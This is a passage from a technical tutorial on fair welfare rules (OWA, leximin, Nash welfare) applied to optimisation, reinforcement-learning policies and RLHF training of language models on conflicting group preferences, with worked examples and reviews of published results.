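If a weight is larger than the one before it, the program has no maximum. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give coefficients of −0.1, −0.2 and 0.5. Overstating a shortfall in a term with a negative coefficient raises the objective, so the solver can increase that shortfall without limit.

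The problem itself is difficult, not just this formulation of it. Rising weights favor unequal allocations, so the score may have several separate peaks. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, giving Ben all 12 hours scores 8.4. Moving one hour to Chi lowers the score to 8.1, but giving Chi all 12 hours raises it to 16.8. A search that accepts only improvements could get stuck at the allocation that gives Ben all the hours.

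Few designers want rising weights for their own sake, but a designer who distrusts the lowest reported utility and gives it zero weight has the same problem, because the second weight is then larger than the first.

Yager's solution uses variables that can only be 0 or 1. To compute the k-th lowest utility, the solver finds the highest level that all but at most k − 1 people reach. Setting a variable to 1 marks a person as an exception. This works for any nonnegative weights, but the solver may have to search through many combinations of exceptions.

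Ogryczak and Olender (2012), in *On MILP Models for the OWA Optimization*, measured solving times on problems of placing facilities near clients. With 15 sites and evenly falling weights, to which both methods apply, the 0/1 version took about 33 times as long as the linear one. The linear version solved problems with 30 sites in about half the time that the 0/1 version needed for 15. Rising weights often increased the solving time, but not always. In the fastest 0/1 version with ten sites, evenly rising weights took about seven times as long as evenly falling ones, while the times for another pair of weightings did not differ.

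### Very large problems

Even the linear program is too large for some systems. Do and Usunier's film recommender ranks up to 15,000 films for each of 15,000 users. The program's size would grow with the number of users times the square of the number of films, which is more than three trillion. Do and Usunier instead improve the rankings in small steps. Each step weights every user by their current welfare rank, finds the policy with the largest weighted sum of welfare, and moves part of the way towards it. Finding that policy is easy because it only requires sorting the films for each user.

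The simple version of this method can move time back and forth between people whose utilities are nearly equal. In the machine-time example, suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and Ben is slightly behind Chi. An hour for Ben is worth 0.3 and an hour for Chi 0.2, so the next step moves time to Ben. Once he is ahead, an hour for him is worth 0.1 and an hour for Chi 0.6, so time moves back to Chi. Do and Usunier smooth the rule so that people with nearly equal utilities get intermediate weights. At the best allocation, weights of 0.267 for Ben and 0.133 for Chi would make an hour for Ben worth the same as an hour for Chi.

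In tests, the simple version levelled off below the best value on the music data. It reached the best value on the film data, but more slowly than the smoothed version. However, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps with smoothing, compared with twice as many for a rule that is already smooth.

### Leximin in rounds

For leximin, solving in rounds avoids the rounding errors of very steep OWA weights. The method, which Ogryczak and Śliwiński published in 2006, solves one program for each position:

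1. Maximise the lowest utility. In the machine-time example, the result is 2.
2. Keep the lowest utility at 2 or more, and maximise the total of the two lowest. The result is 8.67.
3. Keep both results, and maximise the total of all three. The result is 15.33.

The lowest utility can't exceed 2, so in round 2 maximising the total of the two lowest utilities is the same as maximising the second lowest. The shortfall formula makes each total linear, so every round is an ordinary linear program. With n beneficiaries there are n rounds.

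The rounds fix totals rather than any particular person's utility, because the first round can have many solutions. For example, the solver might return the allocation (2, 2, 16), in which Ana and Ben are both at the minimum of 2. A program that then fixed both their utilities at 2 would leave Ben there, although he could have 6.67.

An older method avoids that mistake by fixing a person's utility only if no action could raise it without pushing someone else below the minimum. It therefore fixes Ana's utility but not Ben's. This check works when the controller can mix actions, as it can with hours, but may fail when the controller has to choose one whole plan. If the only plans are (40, 60) and (60, 40), either person could get 60 while the other gets the minimum of 40, so the method has no utility to fix.

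Picking someone to fix anyway can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose two plans give Ana, Ben and Chi (40, 60, 50) and (70, 40, 65). Both have a minimum of 40. If the program finds the first plan, fixes Ana at 40 and maximises the lower of the other two values, it keeps that plan, because the lower of Ben's and Chi's values is 50 there and 40 in the second plan. But the sorted vectors are (40, 50, 60) and (40, 65, 70), so leximin prefers the second plan. The method with totals finds the second plan in round 2, where it compares the sums of the two lowest values, 90 and 105.

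### Solvers that are slightly wrong

Many solvers return only near-best answers, because the problem is hard or the arithmetic is inexact. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the check for stuck people can then fail even when mixing is possible. For example, if two people share one unit, leximin gives each 0.5. If the solver reports a minimum of 0.49, each person could reach 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49. The check therefore finds neither person stuck, and the method may never finish.

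The rounds with totals always finish, but we also need a way to judge their answer. Requiring at least 90% of the leximin utility at each position is too weak. Suppose the best action by leximin has sorted utilities (1, 2, 3) and a second action has (0.9, 1000, 1000). A solver could return a third action with (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) and meet the requirement, although the second action has the same lowest utility and is hundreds of times better at the other positions.

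Hartman and colleagues' 90% standard rejects an action only if another action's value is more than 1/0.9 times as high at some position and at least as high at every earlier position. At 95%, the same standard accepts both C and D for the household, because C's minimum of 40 is more than 95% of D's 42. It rejects B, because C has the same minimum and 60 instead of 45 at the second position. Some designers may welcome this tolerance because Ben and Chi lose so much when the choice moves from C to D. But they should then choose between C and D deliberately, rather than leave the choice to the solver's errors.

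Errors from different rounds can combine. Suppose two people share 200 units, one of them can use at most 100, and the solver guarantees 90% of the best value in each round.

- In round 1, the best minimum is 100, but the solver may report 90.
- In round 2, the best total is 200, which is 110 more than the reported 90. The solver may find only 90% of that, or 99, for a total of 189 and 94.5 for each person.

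The allocation (94.5, 105.5) is also available, and 105.5 is more than 94.5/0.9 = 105. The answer therefore misses the 90% standard, though only just. Hartman and colleagues prove that if the solver guarantees a fraction α in every round, the final answer meets the standard at

α² / (1 − α + α²).

| Guarantee in each round | Guarantee for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 89.0% |
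| 80% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% |

The loss is small for a good solver, and it doesn't grow with the number of people. A solver that sometimes fails at random is a bigger problem for large groups. If each round succeeds 99% of the time, a hundred rounds all succeed only 37% of the time. Running each round several times and keeping the best result reduces this risk.

### What lotteries add

If the designer applies the rule to expected utilities, choosing at random can do better than any single action. Suppose three actions give Ana, Ben and Chi utilities of (9, 0, 3), (0, 9, 3) and (3, 3, 4). The highest minimum from a single action is 3. Choosing each of the first two with a 20% chance and the third with a 60% chance gives everybody an expected utility of 3.6.

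Let p be the probability of each of the first two actions. Ana and Ben then each expect 3 + 3p, and Chi expects 4 − 2p. The minimum of these expected utilities is largest when they are equal, at p = 0.2. In general, the probabilities are the variables in a linear program. Expected utilities are linear in these probabilities, so the OWA program and the leximin rounds work without changes.

Under expected welfare, a lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its actions' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A designer who takes the expected-welfare side of the argument about fair chances can therefore skip optimizing over lotteries.

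A weighted sum proves that no lottery improves on 3.6. With weights of 0.2 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and 0.6 for Chi, each of the three actions has a weighted sum of 3.6, so every lottery over them does too. If everyone expected more than 3.6, the weighted sum would exceed 3.6.

### Leximin from a solver for the sum

An optimization program with one probability per action is too large to solve when there are billions of billions of actions. But many systems already have a good solver for maximizing the sum of utilities. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* that such a solver is enough to find a leximin lottery, as long as it accepts a separate weight for each person.

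A simplified search for the best minimum keeps a short list of actions. It finds the best lottery over them and derives weights that prove no lottery over that list can do better. It then uses the sum solver to check whether any action outside the list has a higher weighted sum.

| Actions on the list | Best minimum | Weights for Ana, Ben, Chi | Sum solver's answer | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
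| (9, 0, 3) | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 9, 3) | 9 |
| The same and (0, 9, 3) | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | (3, 3, 4) | 4 |
| The same and (3, 3, 4) | 3.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Any of the three | 3.6 |

At first Ben has nothing, so he gets all the weight and the solver finds the action that is best for him. Then Chi is behind and gets the weight. In the last row the weighted sum is no higher than the minimum, so the lottery is optimal. The same check would work with billions of actions, since the sum solver searches them all.

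The full method uses a more elaborate search to guarantee a reasonable running time, and repeats that search in rounds to extend the solution from maximin to leximin. It returns a lottery over a manageable number of actions.

Hartman and colleagues prove that if the solver guarantees a fixed fraction of the best weighted sum, the same fraction carries over to the whole leximin result, with no further loss from the rounds. For example, suppose the solver guarantees 90% of the best weighted sum and returns 3.6 in the last row. Then no action's weighted sum is above 4, so no lottery can give everyone more than 4, and 3.6 is at least 90% of the best minimum.

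This guarantee is weaker than the 2023 paper's, requiring only that the result rank at least as high, by leximin, as any other available vector with every entry multiplied by 0.9. Suppose (10, 10, 100), (9, 9, 90) and (9, 50, 50) are available. Then (9, 9, 90) meets the weaker standard because it equals 0.9 times the best vector, (10, 10, 100). It fails the 2023 standard because (9, 50, 50) has the same minimum and a much higher second-lowest value. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether a sum solver can also meet the stricter standard.

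The reduction is most useful when the weighted sum of utilities is easy to maximize but a fair objective is not. Suppose an assistant divides indivisible items among people, and each person's utility is the total value of the items they get. The sum solver gives each item to whoever has the highest weighted value for it, but finding the single division with the highest minimum utility is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With the reduction, this solver is enough to find an exact leximin lottery over divisions. If extra items are worth less to people who already have more, fast methods guarantee half of the optimum, or about 63% with high probability, and doing better than 63% is NP-hard.

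The method requires that no utility be negative and that one option, such as leaving the machine idle, give everybody zero. It uses that option to scale lotteries down, since giving the option a 10% chance cuts every expected utility by a tenth. No utility is negative on the household's original scale, but gains over a baseline can be negative, as Ben's were under plans B and D.

The result is also fair only in expectation. Every action in an exact leximin lottery is Pareto efficient, but one of them may still leave somebody with nothing, as (9, 0, 3) leaves Ben. Hartman and colleagues don't know whether a sum solver helps find the best single action.

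## Choosing policies that act over many steps

So far, each program has chosen one action or one lottery over actions. A controller at a road junction makes thousands of choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. It needs a *policy*, a plan that gives an action or a lottery over actions for each situation.

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. With several beneficiaries, each reward is a vector with one number for each beneficiary. At a road junction, for example, the state could be the queue on each road, the action could be which road gets the green light, and the reward vector could list the negative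 of each road's waiting time.

A person's return is their total reward over the whole run. If the run has no end, the designer can use the long-run average reward per step or *discount* later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

### Scoring each step or the whole run

In the car example, having the car for a Saturday is worth 1, splitting the day gives Ana and Ben 0.4 each, and taking turns gives each an average of 0.5 per Saturday. If the assistant applies maximin to each Saturday separately, it always splits the day, because giving one person the car leaves the other at 0.

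Scoring each step separately can also allow extreme inequality. Suppose a slower handover reduces what each person gets from splitting to 0.2, and the rule is an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Giving the car to either person scores 0.3, and splitting scores 0.2. Ana and Ben tie every week, so a program that breaks ties alphabetically always gives the car to Ana. After ten Saturdays the totals are (10, 0), which the OWA scores at 3. Taking turns gives (5, 5), which scores 5.

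A designer who cares about how people fare over time should therefore apply the rule to returns. Most of the difficulties below arise because an OWA or leximin over returns doesn't break down into separate scores for each step.

### When a stationary policy is enough

A policy is *stationary* if its choice of action depends only on the current state, not on the date or the past. Taking turns is not stationary unless the state records who had the car last. Siddique and colleagues nevertheless prove (Lemma 3.1) that there is always a stationary policy that maximises the generalized Gini welfare of expected returns, as long as policies can choose at random.

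The proof for discounted returns uses *visit frequencies*, which count how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected returns depend only on these frequencies. For any policy with a memory, there is a stationary policy with the same frequencies. In each state, it chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to the state. Everyone therefore has the same expected return under both policies.

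With γ = 0.9, taking turns gives Ana a return of 5.26 and Ben 4.74 if Ana goes first. A stationary policy that gives Ana the car with probability 0.526 every Saturday has the same expected returns. A fair coin does slightly better under the OWA, because each person's expected return is then 5.

The lemma fails if the policy has to be both stationary and deterministic. There are then only three policies for the car: always Ana, always Ben and always splitting the day. With the split back at 0.4, the best of these is always splitting, which gives each person 4 instead of 5.

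Siddique and colleagues also state the lemma for long-run averages, but it doesn't always hold there. Suppose Ana has the car and the assistant can permanently transfer it to Ben. If the assistant does so with 50% probability in the first week and never afterwards, each person's expected average is 0.5. A stationary policy must use the same transfer probability every week while Ana has the car. If that probability is positive, Ben eventually gets the car and the averages for Ana and Ben are (0, 1), while if it is zero, they are (1, 0).

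The paper's general assumptions exclude this case because they require the controller to always be able to return to any state that matters in the long run. Under these assumptions, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the best average welfare but may not reach it. For example, if moving the car between two homes takes a week, moving it less and less often gives higher average welfare than moving it at any fixed rate.

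### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

The best plan can also depend on the state in which planning starts. Siddique and colleagues show this with two states that each offer a choice between Up and Down, a final state, and OWA weights of 5/9 and 4/9. A weekend with the car can have the same structure:

| Day | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Ben has the car: (0, 4) | They share it: (1, 1) |
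| Sunday | Ana has the car: (4, 0) | They share it: (2, 2) |

The first number in each pair is Ana's. Without discounting, the four possible plans give these totals:

| Saturday, Sunday | Totals | OWA value |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Up | (4, 4) | 4.00 |
| Up, Down | (2, 6) | 3.78 |
| Down, Up | (5, 1) | 2.78 |
| Down, Down | (3, 3) | 3.00 |

On Saturday morning, the best plan is for Ben to have the car that day and Ana to have it the next. But suppose the assistant plans again on Sunday and considers only what is left of the weekend. Giving Ana the car scores 1.78 and sharing scores 2, so the assistant now prefers sharing. Ana ends the weekend with 2 and Ben with 6. This is called *dynamic inconsistency*, in which a planner has a reason to abandon the best plan partway through even though nothing unexpected has happened.

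Ordinary dynamic programming fails for the same reason. It solves the last step first and works backwards, assuming that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from whatever state the controller has reached. Here it would choose sharing for Sunday, then Up for Saturday, and reach 3.78 instead of 4. Leximin has the same problem. The sum rule avoids it because Saturday's rewards add the same amount to the total of every option on Sunday.

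The starting state matters less over a long run. Siddique and colleagues prove that if the controller can always return to the states that matter, some policy with the best long-run average welfare does equally well from every starting state. They also bound the loss from optimising discounted returns instead of averages. The bound shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1 and is larger for policies that take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour.

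### Computing a policy from visit frequencies

If the designer knows all the probabilities and rewards, a linear program can find the best policy by treating the visit frequencies as its variables. Siddique and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Ogryczak, Perny and Weng with this approach. Write x(s, a) for the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, d(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The frequencies must be nonnegative and satisfy, for every state s,

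Σₐ x(s, a) = d(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. In words, visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving from somewhere else. Each person's expected return is then a weighted sum of the frequencies:

uᵢ = Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a).

Both expressions are linear, so the designer can add them to the earlier OWA program, with its levels and shortfalls, or to the leximin rounds. Dividing x(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

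In the car example with γ = 0.9, there is one state and the frequencies add up to 10. The program assigns a frequency of 5 to giving the car to Ana, 5 to giving it to Ben and 0 to splitting the day, which means flipping a fair coin every Saturday. In the weekend example, the program chooses Up on both days because it sets all the frequencies together instead of working backwards.

The program needs a variable for every combination of a state and an action. A junction with eight lanes and ten possible queue lengths per lane has 100 million states, so with four light settings there would be 400 million variables.

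### Learning a policy by trial and error

When the model is too large or the probabilities are unknown, a program can learn from experience. *Policy gradient* methods use a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. They estimate how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect the expected return, then adjust the parameters to increase that return.

With several beneficiaries, each person has their own gradient. Siddique and colleagues sort people by their current estimated returns, give the largest OWA weight to the worst-off person's gradient, and add up the weighted gradients. For example, suppose Ana is at 3, Ben is at 7 and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A small change that gives Ana 0.1 and takes 0.15 from Ben raises the weighted total by about 0.017, so it counts as an improvement. If Ana later overtakes Ben, the weights switch.

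Fixed weights do not adjust in this way. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose system maximises completed deliveries and so underserves some locations. When engineers raise the weights for those locations, the system starts to underserve others.

Siddique and colleagues also adapted DQN, a method that learns to predict the return that follows each action. Their version predicts a vector of returns and picks the action whose vector has the highest OWA value. They point out that this version maximises a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, because it applies OWA before averaging over chance. It also learns a deterministic policy, whereas a policy gradient method can learn a randomised one.

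### Keeping a tally of past rewards

The assistant changed its mind on Sunday because it ignored what Ana and Ben had received on Saturday. It can avoid this by adding each person's accrued rewards to the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, sets the reward for each step to the resulting change in welfare:

W(accrued rewards + new rewards) − W(accrued rewards).

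Over a whole run, these changes sum to the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare of having nothing. Each step now has a single reward, so ordinary methods work again. On Sunday the tally is (0, 4), with a welfare of 1.78. Giving Ana the car raises welfare by 2.22 and sharing it raises welfare by 2.00, so Ana gets the car, as planned.

The drawback is the number of possible tallies. If three people compete for one car every Saturday for a year, 26,235 different tallies can occur over the year. With ten people, about 108 billion can. Large systems therefore use neural networks that take the tally as an input and generalise between similar tallies.

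### When a fair policy needs a memory

The August paper argues that the best policy generally has to depend on past rewards. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, argues that policies with memory can achieve higher welfare than stationary ones. Both papers aim to maximise the welfare of expected returns, so they seem to contradict Lemma 3.1.

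In the August paper's example, the controller has one unit left to give. The second person should get it if the accrued rewards are (10, 2), and the first person should get it if they are (2, 10). A policy that doesn't depend on the accrued rewards can't make the right choice in both cases. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Who gets the last unit | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
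|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is behind | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Decided by a coin, whatever the tally | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Always the first person | (7, 6) | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Memory raises expected welfare from 4.9 to 5.1 but does not raise the welfare of expected returns. The August paper's theorem is correct for expected welfare, because the values assigned to the steps of each run add up to the welfare of that run's final totals, which is then averaged over runs. The paper treats expected welfare as equivalent to its stated objective, the welfare of expected returns. The two are equal when outcomes don't depend on chance, or when chance never changes anyone's rank, but not in general.

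The claim in the June paper is weaker than it sounds, because the formal result is only that the best policy with a memory does *at least as well* as the best stationary one. This must be true, since policies with a memory include those that make no use of it. In the paper's example, the tally starts at (10, 0) and the controller can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher, a controller that considers only future rewards picks (5, 5) and ends at (15, 5), which scores 7. Picking (0, 10) would lead to (10, 10), which scores 10.

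But the tally in this example is certain, so a stationary policy can choose (0, 10) in that state. The error comes from ignoring the past while planning, as on Sunday. The paper's proof also compares the policy with memory to a stationary one that considers only later rewards.

The apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing different objectives and different kinds of policy.

| Objective | Policies allowed | Can memory help? |
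|---|---|---|
| Welfare of expected discounted returns | Random or deterministic | No |
| Welfare of expected discounted returns | Deterministic only | Yes, as when taking turns |
| Expected welfare | Random or deterministic | Yes |

Two of the June paper's three methods choose actions deterministically, so memory can genuinely help one of them do better than the other.

A policy that ignores the past can achieve much lower expected welfare than one that remembers it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, chance first gives one unit to one of n users. The controller then chooses one user to leave out and gives a unit to everybody else. A controller with memory leaves out the user who already has a unit, so everyone ends with 1. A stationary policy leaves out the right user with probability only 1/n, and otherwise somebody ends with nothing. With ten users, the expected Nash welfare (the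 geometric mean of their returns) is 1 with memory and 0.1 without. However, leaving out a user at random is ideal under the welfare of expected returns, because it gives everyone an expected return of 1.

A designer can therefore choose a stationary policy for the welfare of expected discounted returns, provided the controller does not replan midway. Replanning could contradict the original plan even if the controller kept a tally of what each person had received, because this objective also counts what people would have received if chance had gone differently. A designer who prefers expected welfare has to give the controller a memory.

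### Why expected welfare is hard to maximise

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is *APX-hard*. This means that no efficient method can guarantee accuracy beyond some limit in every case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns the division of indivisible items into a decision process in which the controller gives one item to one of the users at each step. A deterministic policy for this process is a way of dividing the items, and dividing items to maximise Nash welfare was already known to be APX-hard. The process involves no chance, so the problem stays hard even when the controller can predict the result of every action. Nash welfare of expected returns is much easier to maximise, because a random policy can in effect give someone half an item.

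The same construction shows that expected welfare is hard to maximise under other nonlinear rules, although this difficulty does not arise under the sum rule. For maximin and leximin, the problem becomes finding the division with the highest minimum utility, which is NP-hard. For an OWA with falling weights, suppose two people agree on the value of each item. Their total utility is then fixed, so the OWA value depends only on how much the worse-off person gets, and the best division is the most equal one. Checking whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, so finding this division is too. This argument shows only that the exact optimum is hard to find, whereas the result for Nash welfare also limits approximations.

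Finding the best policy is hard in the worst case, but dynamic programming is fast when there are few possible tallies of what each person has received, as when two people divide items worth small whole numbers. For larger problems, Fan and colleagues propose *Welfare Q-Learning*, which chooses the action that gives the best welfare when estimated future rewards are added to those already accrued. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy because its estimates ignore the tally.

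The weekend example shows how this can go wrong. Assuming the car will be shared on Sunday, the method predicts (2, 6) if Ben has it on Saturday and (3, 3) if they share it. The geometric means are 3.46 and 3, so Ben gets the car. On Sunday the method takes the tally into account and gives the car to Ana, which leads to the best result, (4, 4). But if sharing on Saturday were worth 1.6 each instead of 1, the second prediction would be (3.6, 3.6), and the method would share on both days and miss (4, 4).

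Fan and colleagues tested the method in a taxi simulation with several routes, where it had the highest Nash welfare. The best weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. In a second simulation, an agent collected gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords, and when the researchers raised the value of swords to 50, it gathered them and ignored gems. The Nash agent kept roughly the same balance, since the Nash product doesn't depend on anyone's units. An OWA does depend on them, so a similar change could shift its balance.

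### What the experiments found

Siddique and colleagues compared DQN and two policy gradient methods, A2C and PPO, with versions of the same algorithms trained on generalized Gini welfare. The beneficiaries were two interacting species (sea otters and the abalones they eat), the four roads at a junction, and 16 computers sharing a network. The weights halved at each step from the worst-off beneficiary to the best-off, so among the 16 computers the worst-off had about half the total weight and the ten best-off together had less than 2%.

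The fairness-trained versions had higher welfare scores than the standard versions in every domain tested, and their results were more equal. The standard versions did better on average population density and average waiting time. At the junction, PPO trained for fairness had the highest welfare score, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 changed its results very little.

The June 2026 paper presents three methods for training one network to follow many policies. The network takes the weights as an input, so users can choose a policy after training. The simplest method applies the OWA to predicted returns, the second also includes accrued rewards, and the third also allows random choices. The tests covered the two species, a grid with three kinds of resources, and a shop advertising seven products. With five training runs per method, the new methods had higher welfare scores than three existing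 methods in all three domains. In the resource task, two of the existing methods had low inequality but collected little overall, so low inequality alone did not indicate a good policy.

The paper also reports *hypervolume*, which measures how wide a range of good trade-offs a set of policies covers, not how the worst-off fare. The method with memory and random choices scored 24.4 in the resource task, compared with 17.5 for the best existing method. The gaps were small for the two species (2.91 against 2.82) and the shop (10.62 against 10.55, with a spread between runs of more than 2).

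One of the paper's theoretical claims is that the policies that maximise some weighted sum always include one that maximises the OWA. This is true if random policies count, but it fails in the car example if only deterministic stationary policies do. Among those, splitting the day has the highest OWA value, but it never maximises a weighted sum, because it scores 0.4 and giving the car to whoever has the larger weight always scores at least 0.5.

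The August 2026 paper steers a trained policy during use without changing it. An additional network learns from recorded runs to predict each action's fairness score, which is how much the action would contribute to welfare given the state and the tally. At each step, the controller multiplies each action's original probability by exp(λ × fairness score), where λ sets the steering strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

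Suppose the original policy picks the first of two actions 80% of the time, and the second is fairer. The paper rescales the scores at each step to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so with two actions the scores are −1 and 1. With λ at 1, the probability of the fairer action rises from 20% to 65%. If it started at 0.1%, it would rise to only 0.7%, and an action with a probability of zero would stay at zero. The rescaling also means that a trivial difference in fairness shifts the probabilities as much as a large one.

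The next table gives the average total return, then the average return of the worst-off beneficiary. The beneficiaries are four crops in a harvesting task and three kinds of resources in a maze.

| Task and algorithm | Standard | Steered | Trained for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 804 / 0.03 | 483 / 52.12 |
| Harvest, A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 695 / 0.02 | 614 / 0.00 |
| Harvest, DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 639 / 0.22 | 619 / 0.05 |
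| Maze, PPO | 290 / 0.03 | 296 / 0.22 | 280 / 57.05 |
| Maze, A2C | 281 / 0.18 | 269 / 0.33 | 257 / 2.79 |
| Maze, DQN | 286 / 0.31 | 287 / 0.25 | 286 / 0.24 |

Steering barely helped the worst-off in these two tasks. Training PPO for fairness raised the lowest return by about 52 in the harvest and 57 in the maze. It lowered the total by 217 (31%) in the harvest but by only 10 (3%) in the maze. Fairness training largely failed with the other two algorithms, so the choice of learning method mattered as much as the objective.

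Steering did lower a general measure of inequality. With PPO in the harvest, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 1.00 to 0.88. The three less favoured crops together gained about 80 points, but the worst-off crop still got only 0.03. Steering also raised the total by 104, even though the original policy had been trained to maximise the total. The original training had evidently stopped well short of the best total, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the total a near-optimal policy would lose if it were steered.

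The results were better in the two-species case, where the steered policies produced the most equal populations and the highest minimum. With only two beneficiaries, any transfer from the better-off goes to the worst-off.

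## Training language models on conflicting preferences

The crop and maze problems came with rewards already specified, but a developer who trains a language model for several groups usually has to learn each group's rewards from people's choices between pairs of answers. This step can lose a minority's preferences before any welfare rule is applied.

### What pooling does to a minority

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* that predicts the choices. If the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that an annotator picks the first is

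1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

An answer whose reward is 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes two equally large groups that rank three answers in opposite orders. In the table, the rewards are the same but one group is larger, and annotators always pick the answer with the higher reward.

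| Answer | Reward for the 60% majority | Reward for the 40% minority | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 40% |

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data, a pooled reward model that can assign any reward to each answer ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, shown in the last column. This is the *Borda rule*, a voting method. It ranks A first, although only B gives both groups something. If the groups were equal in size, every answer would win 50% of its comparisons, so the pooled data would not show that B is a compromise.

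The last training step can make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. The pooled rewards of A and B differ by only about 0.27, as do those of B and C. But if the original model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A 93% of the time and C less than 1%. Many developers also replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice, which removes the minority's choices from the data.

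Pooling doesn't always rank the majority's favorite first. If the minority ranked B first, C second and A last, B would win 70% of its comparisons and A 60%, so B would come first even though most people prefer A. But adding three paraphrases of A to the candidates changes the win rates to 54% for A and 52% for B, which puts A first again. Halpern and colleagues also report that a reward model restricted to a limited set of features can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it.

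### The impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training on the worst-off group's reward instead. They begin with a theorem about how badly a pooled model must serve some groups. A group's *alignment gap* is the score of the model that would be best for that group alone, minus the score of the pooled model. Both scores use the group's own reward and include the KL penalty. For a group with a share η of the annotators, the theorem states that

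alignment gap ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are.

Pooled preferences are an average weighted by group size. Suppose a minority of 20% picks the first of two answers 90% of the time, and everyone else picks it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 26%, which is 64 points from the minority's rate but only 16 points from the majority's. Each distance equals the 80-point disagreement multiplied by the other group's share.

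The theorem assumes that each group's choices follow the standard formula, that rewards are linear in a fixed set of bounded features, and that there is enough data to learn the pooled preferences exactly. With more than two groups, it covers only a group that is the furthest from some reference group. Chakraborty and colleagues thank two readers for finding a bug in an earlier proof of the lemma behind it. The published proof sketch squares the distance between the pooled and the group's own reward parameters, so it seems to support a bound with ε²(1 − η)², not ε(1 − η). The squared bound is weaker but also grows as a group gets smaller or more distinctive.

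"Impossibility" is a misleading name for this result, because it compares a shared model with the one each group would choose if nobody else mattered. When two groups want different models, no shared model can match both, including one trained by maximin. The theorem is a good reason to expect pooling preferences to serve small, unusual groups badly, but it doesn't show that maximin distributes the losses from disagreement any better.

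### Clustering people and raising the lowest score

MaxMin-RLHF first learns a separate reward model for each group. Nobody has to label the annotators, because the program finds the groups itself:

1. Start with a rough reward model for each of a fixed number of groups.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its assigned annotators, and return to step 2 until the process settles.

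For example, suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the annotator joins the first model's group.

Detecting conflicting preferences requires more than one comparison from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each annotator makes only one, a population indifferent between two answers produces the same results as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart.

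The program then looks for the model with the highest value of

(lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (KL divergence from the original model).

In each round, the method finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current model and makes an ordinary RLHF update using that group's reward model. A group's size no longer matters, but the result depends heavily on how each reward model is scaled, because the method compares reward levels across models that were learned separately.

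The objective averages each group's reward over prompts before taking the minimum, so it applies the welfare function to expected utilities. A model that pleases one group on half the prompts and the other group on the rest can therefore score as well as one that compromises on every prompt.

The KL penalty limits how much the worst-off group's welfare can improve. Suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

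| Model | Probabilities of A, B and C | Majority's expected reward | Minority's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Maximin, β = 1 | 44%, 36%, 20% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
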